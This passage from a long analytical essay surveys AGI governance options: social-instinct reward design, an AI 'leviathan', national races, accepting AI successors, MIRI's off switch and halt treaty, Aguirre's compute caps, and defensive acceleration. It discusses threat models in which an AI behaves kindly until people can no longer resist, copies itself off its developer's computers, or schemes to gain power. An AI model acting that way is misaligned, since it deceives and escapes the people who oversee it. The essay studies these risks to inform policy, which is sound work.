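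This proposal depends on Byrnes's theory of the brain, set out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns almost everything from experience, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains reactions specified by genes. The steering subsystem makes pain feel bad and food feel good to a hungry person, and Byrnes thinks it also contains the instincts behind compassion and friendship. If researchers worked out how those instincts operate, they might be able to write something similar into an AGI's reward function, the part of its training that determines which results it learns to seek.

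Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough to make it kind. Children learn kindness from their parents partly because they find their parents' affection rewarding. An AGI without the right drives might learn to recognise kindness well but never care about it.

Human instincts include spite as well as compassion, and in *Social drives 1* Byrnes traces both to a single brain circuit. He divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude (pleasure in others' misfortunes) and provocation. Designers would presumably want an AI to have sympathy without schadenfreude, but nobody knows whether the better instincts would work alone. People's sense of fairness, for instance, may depend partly on their anger at cheats.

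An AGI that wants approval could still behave badly. One reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that people often seek their own group's approval even when the group is doing something evil. The reader also asked whether an AGI might see humans as people see birds, as real creatures whose preferences don't matter very much. If it cared mainly about the approval of other AGIs, its social instincts might work well without benefiting humans.

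Byrnes says he couldn't predict in detail what a social-instinct AGI would do, but he would be inclined to trust it as he trusts the next generation of humans. But people can trust the next generation partly because no single member will control everything, and because it grows up slowly among older people who can respond to its mistakes.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says his ideas for giving an AGI human-like social instincts need much more scrutiny. He dislikes some features of a world run by autonomous AIs, but he thinks it will probably arrive anyway and that somebody should prepare for it. Before anyone gave such an AGI authority, he would have to show that these instincts produce kindness in a mind with very different abilities, and that they would persist as the AGI learned and changed.

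### An AI with only the power to stop others

An AI might not need to share all human values if its only job were to stop dangerous projects. Yudkowsky later recommended that the first AGI carry out a "pivotal act" to end the immediate danger from other AI. The Pivotal Tool in Wei Dai's list would do much the same by shutting down dangerous projects. People could then take their time deciding what to do next, and they might be able to agree on extrapolated volition in advance.

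A limited task, such as disabling the world's most advanced AI projects, is easier to specify than the good of humanity, but an AI able to do it would still be extremely powerful. The countries that owned those projects might see the intervention as an act of war. Unless the effects were permanent, somebody could restart the work.

An AI leviathan would deal with that last problem by staying in place. Convergence Analysis describes it as a well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses one, with the power to keep humanity secure. Bostrom considered a global enforcement agency of this kind in *Superintelligence*. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The first developer could set up an AI leviathan alone, or several countries could do so by agreement.

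Convergence Analysis argues that a leviathan isn't worth having if its AI is more likely to have bad goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. This seems to be the wrong comparison. If there were a 40% chance that the AI had bad goals and a 30% chance that the moratorium would succeed, people should reject the leviathan under this rule, even though its 60% chance of success would be twice the moratorium's. The chance that the AI has bad goals should be compared with the chance that the moratorium would *fail*, taking into account how bad each failure would be. A failed moratorium might leave time to try something else, while a leviathan with bad goals probably wouldn't.

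Samuel Hammond, who writes about AI and government, is often associated with the idea, but he is as much a critic as a supporter. In his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he uses "AI Leviathan" to name one danger, that a single world power keeps order through surveillance and social credit scores. The opposite danger is that governments collapse because they can't keep up with private organisations that use AI. In the second essay, he looks for a path between the two, borrowing Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other.

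In his third essay, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond mentions a "constrained AI Leviathan" as the ideal but leaves the details for a fourth. He spends most of the essay imagining what would happen if the US government barely changed. People gradually turn to private companies for security, schooling and settling disputes. By about 2045, engineers in a private city are ready to switch on a superintelligence, and nobody can stop them. This is a reasonable argument for *some* authority that can enforce rules, but it doesn't show that the authority should be an AI. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) call the same two dangers a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan" in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.

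A bounded leviathan would leave people some control, but any limit that protects people from the leviathan could also weaken its enforcement.

| Limit on the leviathan | What people could do | How a dangerous project might get through |
|---|---|---|
| People approve each intervention | Refuse a mistaken or abusive one | It finishes before they decide |
| People can reverse interventions | Reopen a project that was harmless | Its owners bribe or mislead the reviewers |
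| The mandate expires every ten years | End the arrangement | Its owners wait, or campaign against renewal |
| No limits | Nothing | The leviathan fails to detect it |

Suppose a leviathan without limits has a 1% chance each year of doing something disastrous. Over a century, the risk would be 63%. A human veto that prevented nine out of ten of these disasters would reduce it to about 10%. But if the people with the veto also had a 2% chance each year of wrongly protecting a dangerous project, the total risk would rise to 88%, or to 26% if that chance were only 0.2%. A bounded leviathan is therefore safer only if its overseers are reliable, and doubts about human overseers were a large part of the reason for giving an AI authority.

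### A national project that wins the race

One country could try to become the leviathan by building superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that whoever had it would completely dominate those who didn't, so democracies should build it first. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has also described AI as a race the United States is winning (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

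Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that they make racing a bad idea. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. A country that raced would then have to overcome three dangers.

The first danger is war. A superintelligence that could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's survival, so the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict. Better security wouldn't solve this, because a rival that lost the chance to keep up by stealing the research would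 have more reason to attack.

The country might also lose control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. That speed would leave researchers little time to develop new safety methods, and competition would encourage them to spend less effort on safety.

Even if the country avoided war and kept control of the system, the few people who directed it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could end the democracy the project was meant to defend. If the country had an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding them all.

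Supporters can reply that holding back is worse if a rival doesn't do the same. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, even though this puts everyone at risk.

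But China's decision may depend on what the United States does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 10, winning alone at 6, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is better when

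10*q* > 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be more than one-third. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be better whatever the other side did. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a victory would be worth once leaders had taken account of the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny. Leaders who thought those risks were small might still choose to race.

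Rendall and colleagues say China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could create the competitor it fears by racing. They also think a race could cause a war even if the fears behind it were mistaken. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and both sides might expect to win. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every measure that protects a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, there is less reason to race, but a government that didn't believe him might still strike first.

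To justify a national project, its supporters would have to show that it could finish without provoking an attack, keep control during very rapid progress, and later give up or share the power it had gained. The last may be the hardest, because nobody could force the winner to do it.

### Consent and autonomy under a kind AI

Even an AI with excellent values would rule many people who hadn't agreed to it. Byrnes thinks most people alive today wouldn't want anyone to create a new intelligent species. Extrapolated volition would count their wishes, but the fact that someone would agree after long reflection doesn't mean they have agreed.

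Yudkowsky accepts that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Fred should have the final say, because people are too eager to interfere in one another's lives. He thinks a superintelligence needs different rules, since granting a disastrous wish would be little better than murder. This is convincing when Fred is about to kill himself by accident, but less so when he understands the choice and simply wants to live differently. An AI with this authority would have to tell these cases apart.

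A more promising reply is that people could agree on a method without agreeing on its results. Yudkowsky compares them to two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass but both trust experiments to settle it. Such agreement would be real consent if somebody asked people. Even then, if 70% voted in favour, the other 30% would have nowhere else to go. A negotiated plan, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal for a handover in 2040, would at least give governments a chance to refuse.

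People might also lose much of their freedom. Yudkowsky cites the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect humans from all harm and leave them no liberty. He would prefer the AI to maintain a few background rules simple enough for everyone to understand. It might prevent murders and pandemics but let people climb dangerous mountains and marry the wrong person. People would have a good deal of freedom in ordinary life, but they could not make large decisions that the rules excluded.

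Byrnes notes that infants, retired people and pets can live well because others care for them, and that many retired people are happy without paid work. But retired people can vote, and most of those who look after them expect to retire too. Under an AI authority, humans would be closer to pets. A kind AI might let people run their own towns and countries, but if it could always overrule them, they would govern only with its permission.

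The same dependence makes a sovereign AI a single point of failure. One safeguard is Yudkowsky's requirement that a young AI stop and call a programmer when its predictions become too uncertain, but an AI that was confidently wrong wouldn't stop. The case for giving an AI authority therefore depends on whether people could test its values before they lost the power to refuse.

### Accepting AI successors

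Some people don't think humans need to stay in control. The AI researchers Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Jürgen Schmidhuber expect AI to succeed humanity and don't regard this as a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines humanity's "mind children" and thought people should bow out when they could no longer contribute. The analogy is to parents, who don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will one day run the world without them.

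If AIs could have richer lives than humans, it might be prejudiced to care about the future only if humans were in it. But this doesn't justify harming people alive now. Children usually take over from their parents as the parents grow old, without pushing them aside.

Supporters of this view would have to show that the successors would have experiences. Without them, the result could be what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", a world full of remarkable achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AIs to be conscious, though he admits this is controversial. Supporters would also have to show that the successors' lives would be good, because conscious AIs could suffer, possibly in enormous numbers.

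People who welcome AI successors would also need to explain why we should hurry. According to Byrnes, Sutton and Schmidhuber do little to steer the transition except try to speed it up. But competition might favour successors that cared only about making more copies of themselves. Even people who welcome AI successors therefore have good reason to care which ones arrive, and would need much of the same alignment research as people who don't. It's also unclear why humans would have to disappear, since a civilisation with the resources of many stars could easily spare them one planet.

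In a January 2026 essay, the economist Jakub Growiec considers a less extreme possibility, that humans could lose control to AI and still have a good future. In his account, AI could take over violently or gradually narrow the range of decisions it left to people. People could also give up some control voluntarily, only for the change to become permanent and coercive. He also asks whether losing control might ultimately be good for people.

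Whether people should give authority to an AI that shares their values depends partly on why they value control. If they value it only because it protects their health, freedom and relationships, they could give it up as long as the AI reliably protected those things. But if governing themselves is part of what makes their lives good, a world run by AI would lack something important, however comfortable it was. Many people probably value control for both reasons.

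Anyone who answered yes to Growiec's question would have to show that the good outcome would last after people lost the power to insist on it. They would also need a way to tell in advance whether it would last. During the voluntary stage, the only time when people could still change their minds, an AI that intended to look after them forever might behave exactly like one that was waiting until they couldn't resist.

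## The case for not building AGI

If people can't tell a trustworthy AGI from one that is waiting for a chance to take control, they could decline to build either. Byrnes describes those who favour this as an uneasy coalition, because some want to delay AGI and others never want it built. Both groups could support the same ban for years, but they disagree about what, if anything, should end it.

### "Not yet" and "not ever"

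Humanity can still build AGI after waiting too long, but may not get a second chance if it builds AGI too early. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, therefore thinks it is better to wait, since almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits once AGI was safe. Some people would die in the meantime of diseases that AGI might have cured, but a catastrophe would deprive everyone of those benefits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller disasters that are hundreds of times less likely.

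The case for never building AGI needs a different argument, that no amount of waiting would help. According to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the problem of controlling AGI has no solution. The article relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued in 2022 that people can't understand or predict even today's systems and so have no hope of controlling much more intelligent ones. This conclusion seems too strong, because ignorance about today's systems doesn't prove that every possible design is uncontrollable. Aguirre is sympathetic to such arguments but notes that they are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics. He still hopes that somebody could build a general intelligence by completely different methods and prove it safe.

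Other people want a permanent ban because they like living in a human world and would rather improve it than see machines transform it. No technical discovery could refute that preference, but later generations might not share it. Byrnes thinks nobody can know which AI policies will make sense in 50 years, let alone 50,000. H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a world in which humans went more than 10,000 years without AGI, but H.F. later decided that permanently stalling technology wasn't realistic.

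In September 2026, two members of the US Congress combined the two positions in one bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The permanent ban would cover what most people would call AGI, because *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the UK also sought a ban.

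### The off switch and the halt

The most detailed plans for delaying AGI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI anywhere in the world. They want governments to use it for a "halt", a global moratorium that might last decades, but they don't expect everyone to agree on that yet. Governments worried only about terrorists using AI would still have reason to build the switch.

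The off switch would rely mainly on monitoring specialised computer chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of these chips, a few companies make nearly all of them, and they are much easier to find and count than software. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones, and check how they were being used, if possible without seeing private data. Governments would also watch for research that made advanced AI cheaper to build. They could then shut down a single unsafe system or a whole project, and stop companies from training new models, or from running or further training existing ones.

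Several events could trigger a halt. An AI might copy itself out of its developer's computers and try to gain power, or a developer might catch one scheming. Governments would first contain the immediate danger, then pause development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. The United States might pause alone at first if it had a large enough lead. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the paper adds that people might choose not to wait for a warning, since a catastrophe could come without one.

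Warnings may also fail to persuade anyone. Barnett and Scher observe that some people find evidence of AI risk convincing that others don't find compelling at all. After the break-ins of 2026, for example, governments responded with investigations and proposed laws but no halt.

Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three others. In a US National Project, the government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under a Light-Touch approach, companies make most of the decisions, much as they do now. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, rival countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

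| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they apply to a halt that countries have already agreed on. If negotiations failed and governments began attacking one another's data centres, the result would look more like Threat of Sabotage. That arrangement is delicate, because each project's security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. The table has no column for stagnation, where the halt would probably do worst, though Barnett and Scher do list "slow AI benefits" among its drawbacks and admit that the halt is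 "not a complete strategy".

### What a treaty would ban

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for the halt, to be led by the United States and China. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training with more would be illegal. OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the ban on new models would start at less than a tenth of that amount.

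Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden group of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Counting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. They therefore propose banning research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into training methods that inspectors couldn't detect.

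Scher and colleagues regret that their plan restricts research, and the restrictions would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted projects used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to check compliance but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. That boundary matters because a discovery that makes a medical model cheaper might also make a dangerous model possible.

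The draft may also have come too late to stop AI development at the point Scher and colleagues intended. They wanted to stop before anyone trained a model that could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's software in early 2025 and now writes more than 80%. A halt that began today would probably need some of these more intrusive controls.

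### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. He thinks each property is much easier to manage when at least one of the others is missing.

| System | What it lacks | How the law would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| A brilliant question-answering system that takes no action | Autonomy | Its developer pays for harm only if at fault |
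| A self-driving car | Generality | The same, plus today's vehicle rules |
| A modest personal assistant | High intelligence | Its developer pays for harm only if at fault |
| Full AGI | Nothing | Its developer pays for any harm, and needs a licence to build it |

For full AGI, executives could also face criminal charges. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build it until they could make it safe. Liability would work better for moderate harms than for the worst ones, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. He accepts that liability can't prevent large disasters by itself, so he would add licences. At the top level, a developer would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and control before starting work.

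Aguirre would also limit computing to 10^27 FLOP in total for any model and 10^20 FLOP per second while it runs. The speed limit, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do, is meant to stop an AI from thinking too much faster than people. The limit on total computing is 1,000 times the threshold for the ban in MIRI's treaty, and was more than developers had used for any model when he proposed it in March 2025. He intends these caps to prevent superintelligence and admits that they probably wouldn't stop a dangerous AGI.

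The chips could enforce some of the rules themselves. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly, since no reply can travel faster than light. It could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. Modern phones already have similar hardware to lock out thieves.

Within these limits, Aguirre would have developers keep building what he calls Tool AI, which includes oracles, highly capable narrow systems, and general systems at about the human level. Developers could combine several of these systems with ordinary software into something very capable, as long as people could follow what each part was doing.

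The hardest part may be keeping the three properties apart. Aguirre acknowledges that improving one tends to improve the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He was writing before AI agents could do a day's skilled work on their own. In late 2026, closing the gates would partly mean taking away systems that people already use.

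### Whether a world of tools would stagnate

Some of the most useful AI systems need very little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used around 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Even under MIRI's treaty, anyone could train a similar system without asking permission. The treaty also explicitly allows AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation and self-driving cars. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger.

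Human experts can do a great deal with more general models too. According to Common Dreams, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's Claude chatbot. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Aguirre has this kind of partnership in mind, in which a person with a good question uses a powerful tool to answer it.

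However, the proof is also an argument against halting too early. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues published a year before the proof, no company could have trained a new model on the scale of the leading ones. A halt now could let people keep existing models, but they would never learn what the next ones might have found. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a proof needs no clinical trial and a computer can check it.

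Supporters of a ban are fairly open about the losses. "Engineering the future", a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, says that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that medical advances would be of little use to a collapsed society. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. Sytsma's model suggests that the economic loss could be large, but it assumes that developers have already made AI agents safe, which supporters of a ban doubt.

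"Not yet" is therefore a delay, provided something eventually ends it. "Not ever" would lead to stagnation unless tools and human effort delivered most of the same benefits, perhaps over centuries. Aguirre thinks we might lose "surprisingly little" without AGI. This seems plausible for medicine and energy over the next few decades, but much less so for everything a civilisation might achieve in a million years.

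### Ways out of a halt

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the AI.

Some people hope AI could do the research quickly enough to make a long halt unnecessary. Aguirre compares this plan to a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only if its leaders happen to care about ferns. In the analogy, nobody checks whether the message has changed along the way. Careful researchers would check, but each check would be harder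 than the one before.

During a halt, researchers could test safety methods only on systems weak enough to be legal, and a method that worked on those might fail on a superintelligence. Governments would eventually have to approve a larger system without having seen the methods work at that scale.

They might also disagree about when to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty says that the United States and China would run it by unanimous consent, with a review every three years. If each had an independent 70% chance of accepting the evidence at a given review, both would accept it 49% of the time. With five council members, all would accept it only 17% of the time. A country could leave with a year's notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it could not build superintelligence. A dispute might therefore prolong the halt or break it.

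Another option is to make humans more intelligent by biological means, so that they could solve alignment or find a better plan. Methods could include choosing embryos with genes linked to intelligence, altering genes in adults, and connecting brains to computers. Barnett and Scher mention improving human intelligence as one thing to explore during a moratorium. If it worked, the people deciding what to build would still have human instincts and relationships. Their values might not be good, but they would be more familiar than an AI's.

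Byrnes thinks such people might arrive too late to affect AGI and might be only a little more capable than today's best researchers. Timing is a much less serious concern if there is a halt. A child born from a selected embryo in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, which is far too late if companies build AGI this decade but early enough for a 40-year moratorium. Gene therapy and brain implants could be faster, but nobody has shown that either makes healthy adults much more intelligent.

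His doubt about scale matters less if enhanced people only need to solve alignment, since even a modest improvement would help. But some enthusiasts want them to become the superintelligences of the future, possibly by merging with AI. Byrnes expects biological brains to fall far behind machines, because neurons are slow and a skull has limited room for them. Enhanced humans could stay in charge only if something permanently prevented anyone from building better machines, so this plan would still need the ban.

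Aguirre's essay is less favorable to human enhancement, and lists human bioengineering and eugenics among the things humanity has wisely limited or refused to do. Enhancement would also give some families a large advantage over others, and it could take a generation to learn whether it had made people wiser or only cleverer.

### Whether governments would agree

A ban would need more cooperation than any earlier arms treaty, because one country that refused could undo it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years.

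The historical precedents are only partly encouraging. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But those technologies brought modest benefits, while AI will be enormously valuable before it becomes too dangerous. AI chips also have many harmless uses. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says the precedents show that governments have done similar things before, not that this treaty would be normal or easy.

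Supporters reply that leaders would cooperate if they understood the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who expected a superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. They would have nothing to gain from winning the race, whatever the other side did. Abecassis adds that former enemies have often allied against a common threat.

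This argument is convincing about leaders who hold that belief, but few seem to. In September 2026, Berliner Zeitung quoted President Trump as saying that whoever wins at AI wins. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI (Trager, 2026, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his essay for *Foreign Affairs*). Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still said that the political will didn't exist when they published a new version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in July.

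Governments could start with smaller steps. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure, then share information about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the UK ban superintelligence domestically and then recruit other countries. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies also asked the US government to work with other countries on ways to slow AI if necessary, which would prepare governments to act without committing them to a halt.

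But preparation could become an excuse for delay. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, advises against merely keeping the option of a shutdown open. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. If that is right, the gradual approach is too slow. Still, if nobody will sign the full treaty, keeping the option open is better than doing nothing.

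Enforcement is the most dangerous part of the draft treaty. The treaty would allow countries to use sanctions and, as a last resort, limited cyberattacks or military strikes against anyone building superintelligence. The threat might deter a small country, but a strike on a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

### Whether a ban would freeze a bad order

Stopping AI research everywhere would require powerful tools for control. Inspectors would know where the chips are, what they are used for and which scientists might be breaking the rules. A government could use the same powers to spy on its opponents or keep smaller countries from catching up. The United States and China could also veto any change, so other countries might have to live under rules they had no part in writing.

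Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse. They say that if a company built an aligned superintelligence now, perhaps one to ten people would control it and might never have to give up that power. A halt would prevent this while people worked out how to govern such systems. MIRI adds that the risk would be much greater if one country won the race and then imposed a halt on everyone else, and relatively low if many countries built the off switch together.

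The comparison with an uncontrolled race is fair, but it doesn't show that a halt is safe. Barnett and Scher rate a halt's risk of harmful lock-in as medium, the same as for the Light-Touch approach. The strongest protection against lock-in may be that rulers would have no superintelligent police or soldiers. They would still depend on human officials who could refuse orders, and they would still grow old and die. A bad government could last a long time under a halt, but its citizens would have much the same chance of removing it as people have had in the past.

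## The case for many AIs with defence kept ahead of attack

Some people would let many companies, governments and individuals build powerful AI, rather than halt development or put a single AI in charge. They want to prevent anyone from dominating the rest, and they would rely on protective technology to limit the harm anyone could do. This would avoid stagnation because progress would continue, but it would avoid loss of control only if defenders could cope with the most dangerous systems anyone built.

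### Defensive acceleration

The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. A cheap kit for making viruses would be much less dangerous if the world could already detect a new disease within days and produce a vaccine within weeks. In 2002 Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development.

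Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a broader programme on a similar idea. He calls it *d/acc*, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). He wants technology to advance quickly, with most of the effort going into tools that are better for protection than for attack and that need no central authority. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, because where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or end up under a protector who stays in charge permanently.

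He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the pandemic is over in two months.

The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would normally infect three others on average, and clean air halves that, the average falls to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that cut their own transmission by 80%, it falls to 0.78. Starting from a thousand cases, the tenth round of infection would then produce about 80 new cases, compared with 59 million at three infections each. These defences would work equally well against a natural virus and an AI-designed one, and nobody would need to find out who released it.

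However, defenders must install the filters in millions of buildings before an attack, while an attacker needs to release a virus only once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers often have the advantage in biology and infrastructure. Buterin says the best objection to his programme came from AI safety researchers, who told him that half a century might be enough to build all these defences, but AGI could be three years away.

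The first of Buterin's two answers is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, starting with users, then developers and the companies that run the systems. He would also consider liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. This would give a hospital a strong reason to secure its computers, though it seems harsh on a small hospital facing a superhuman attacker. Liability also wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

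If liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The bodies couldn't favour anybody, because they could not authorise one chip without authorising all of them. If each body accidentally missed one deadline in 100, the chips would have a 79% chance of stopping at least once in a typical year, so the system would need a grace period. The proposal concedes that a decentralised plan might need a central switch.

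### A technology that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have much more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and existing institutions to keep it under control.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because firms have to protect confidential data, retrain staff and change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that there is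 a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. The events of 2026 are better evidence, and they are mixed. Invention has been very fast, and so has diffusion in software, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Medicine still has to wait for clinical trials, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

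Slow diffusion also offers limited reassurance, because it slows defenders more than attackers. A hospital has to test a security update before installing it, but a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so slow adoption by customers did nothing to prevent them.

### Six months to repair software

In software security, attackers and defenders both already use AI, so people can see how the contest is going. Developers give selected defenders early access to their strongest models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which earlier models had already searched. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, has fixed many of them. The researchers also used the model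 to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Because the same skills are so useful to attackers, OpenAI restricts the model to approved customers.

This advantage lasts only until somebody releases an open-weight model that is just as good. In October 2026, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the abilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used different tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. One of its tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders,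 so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. An open-weight model may have few safeguards even before anyone tampers with it. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, Z.ai's previous model refused no tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Open-weight models are also becoming easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

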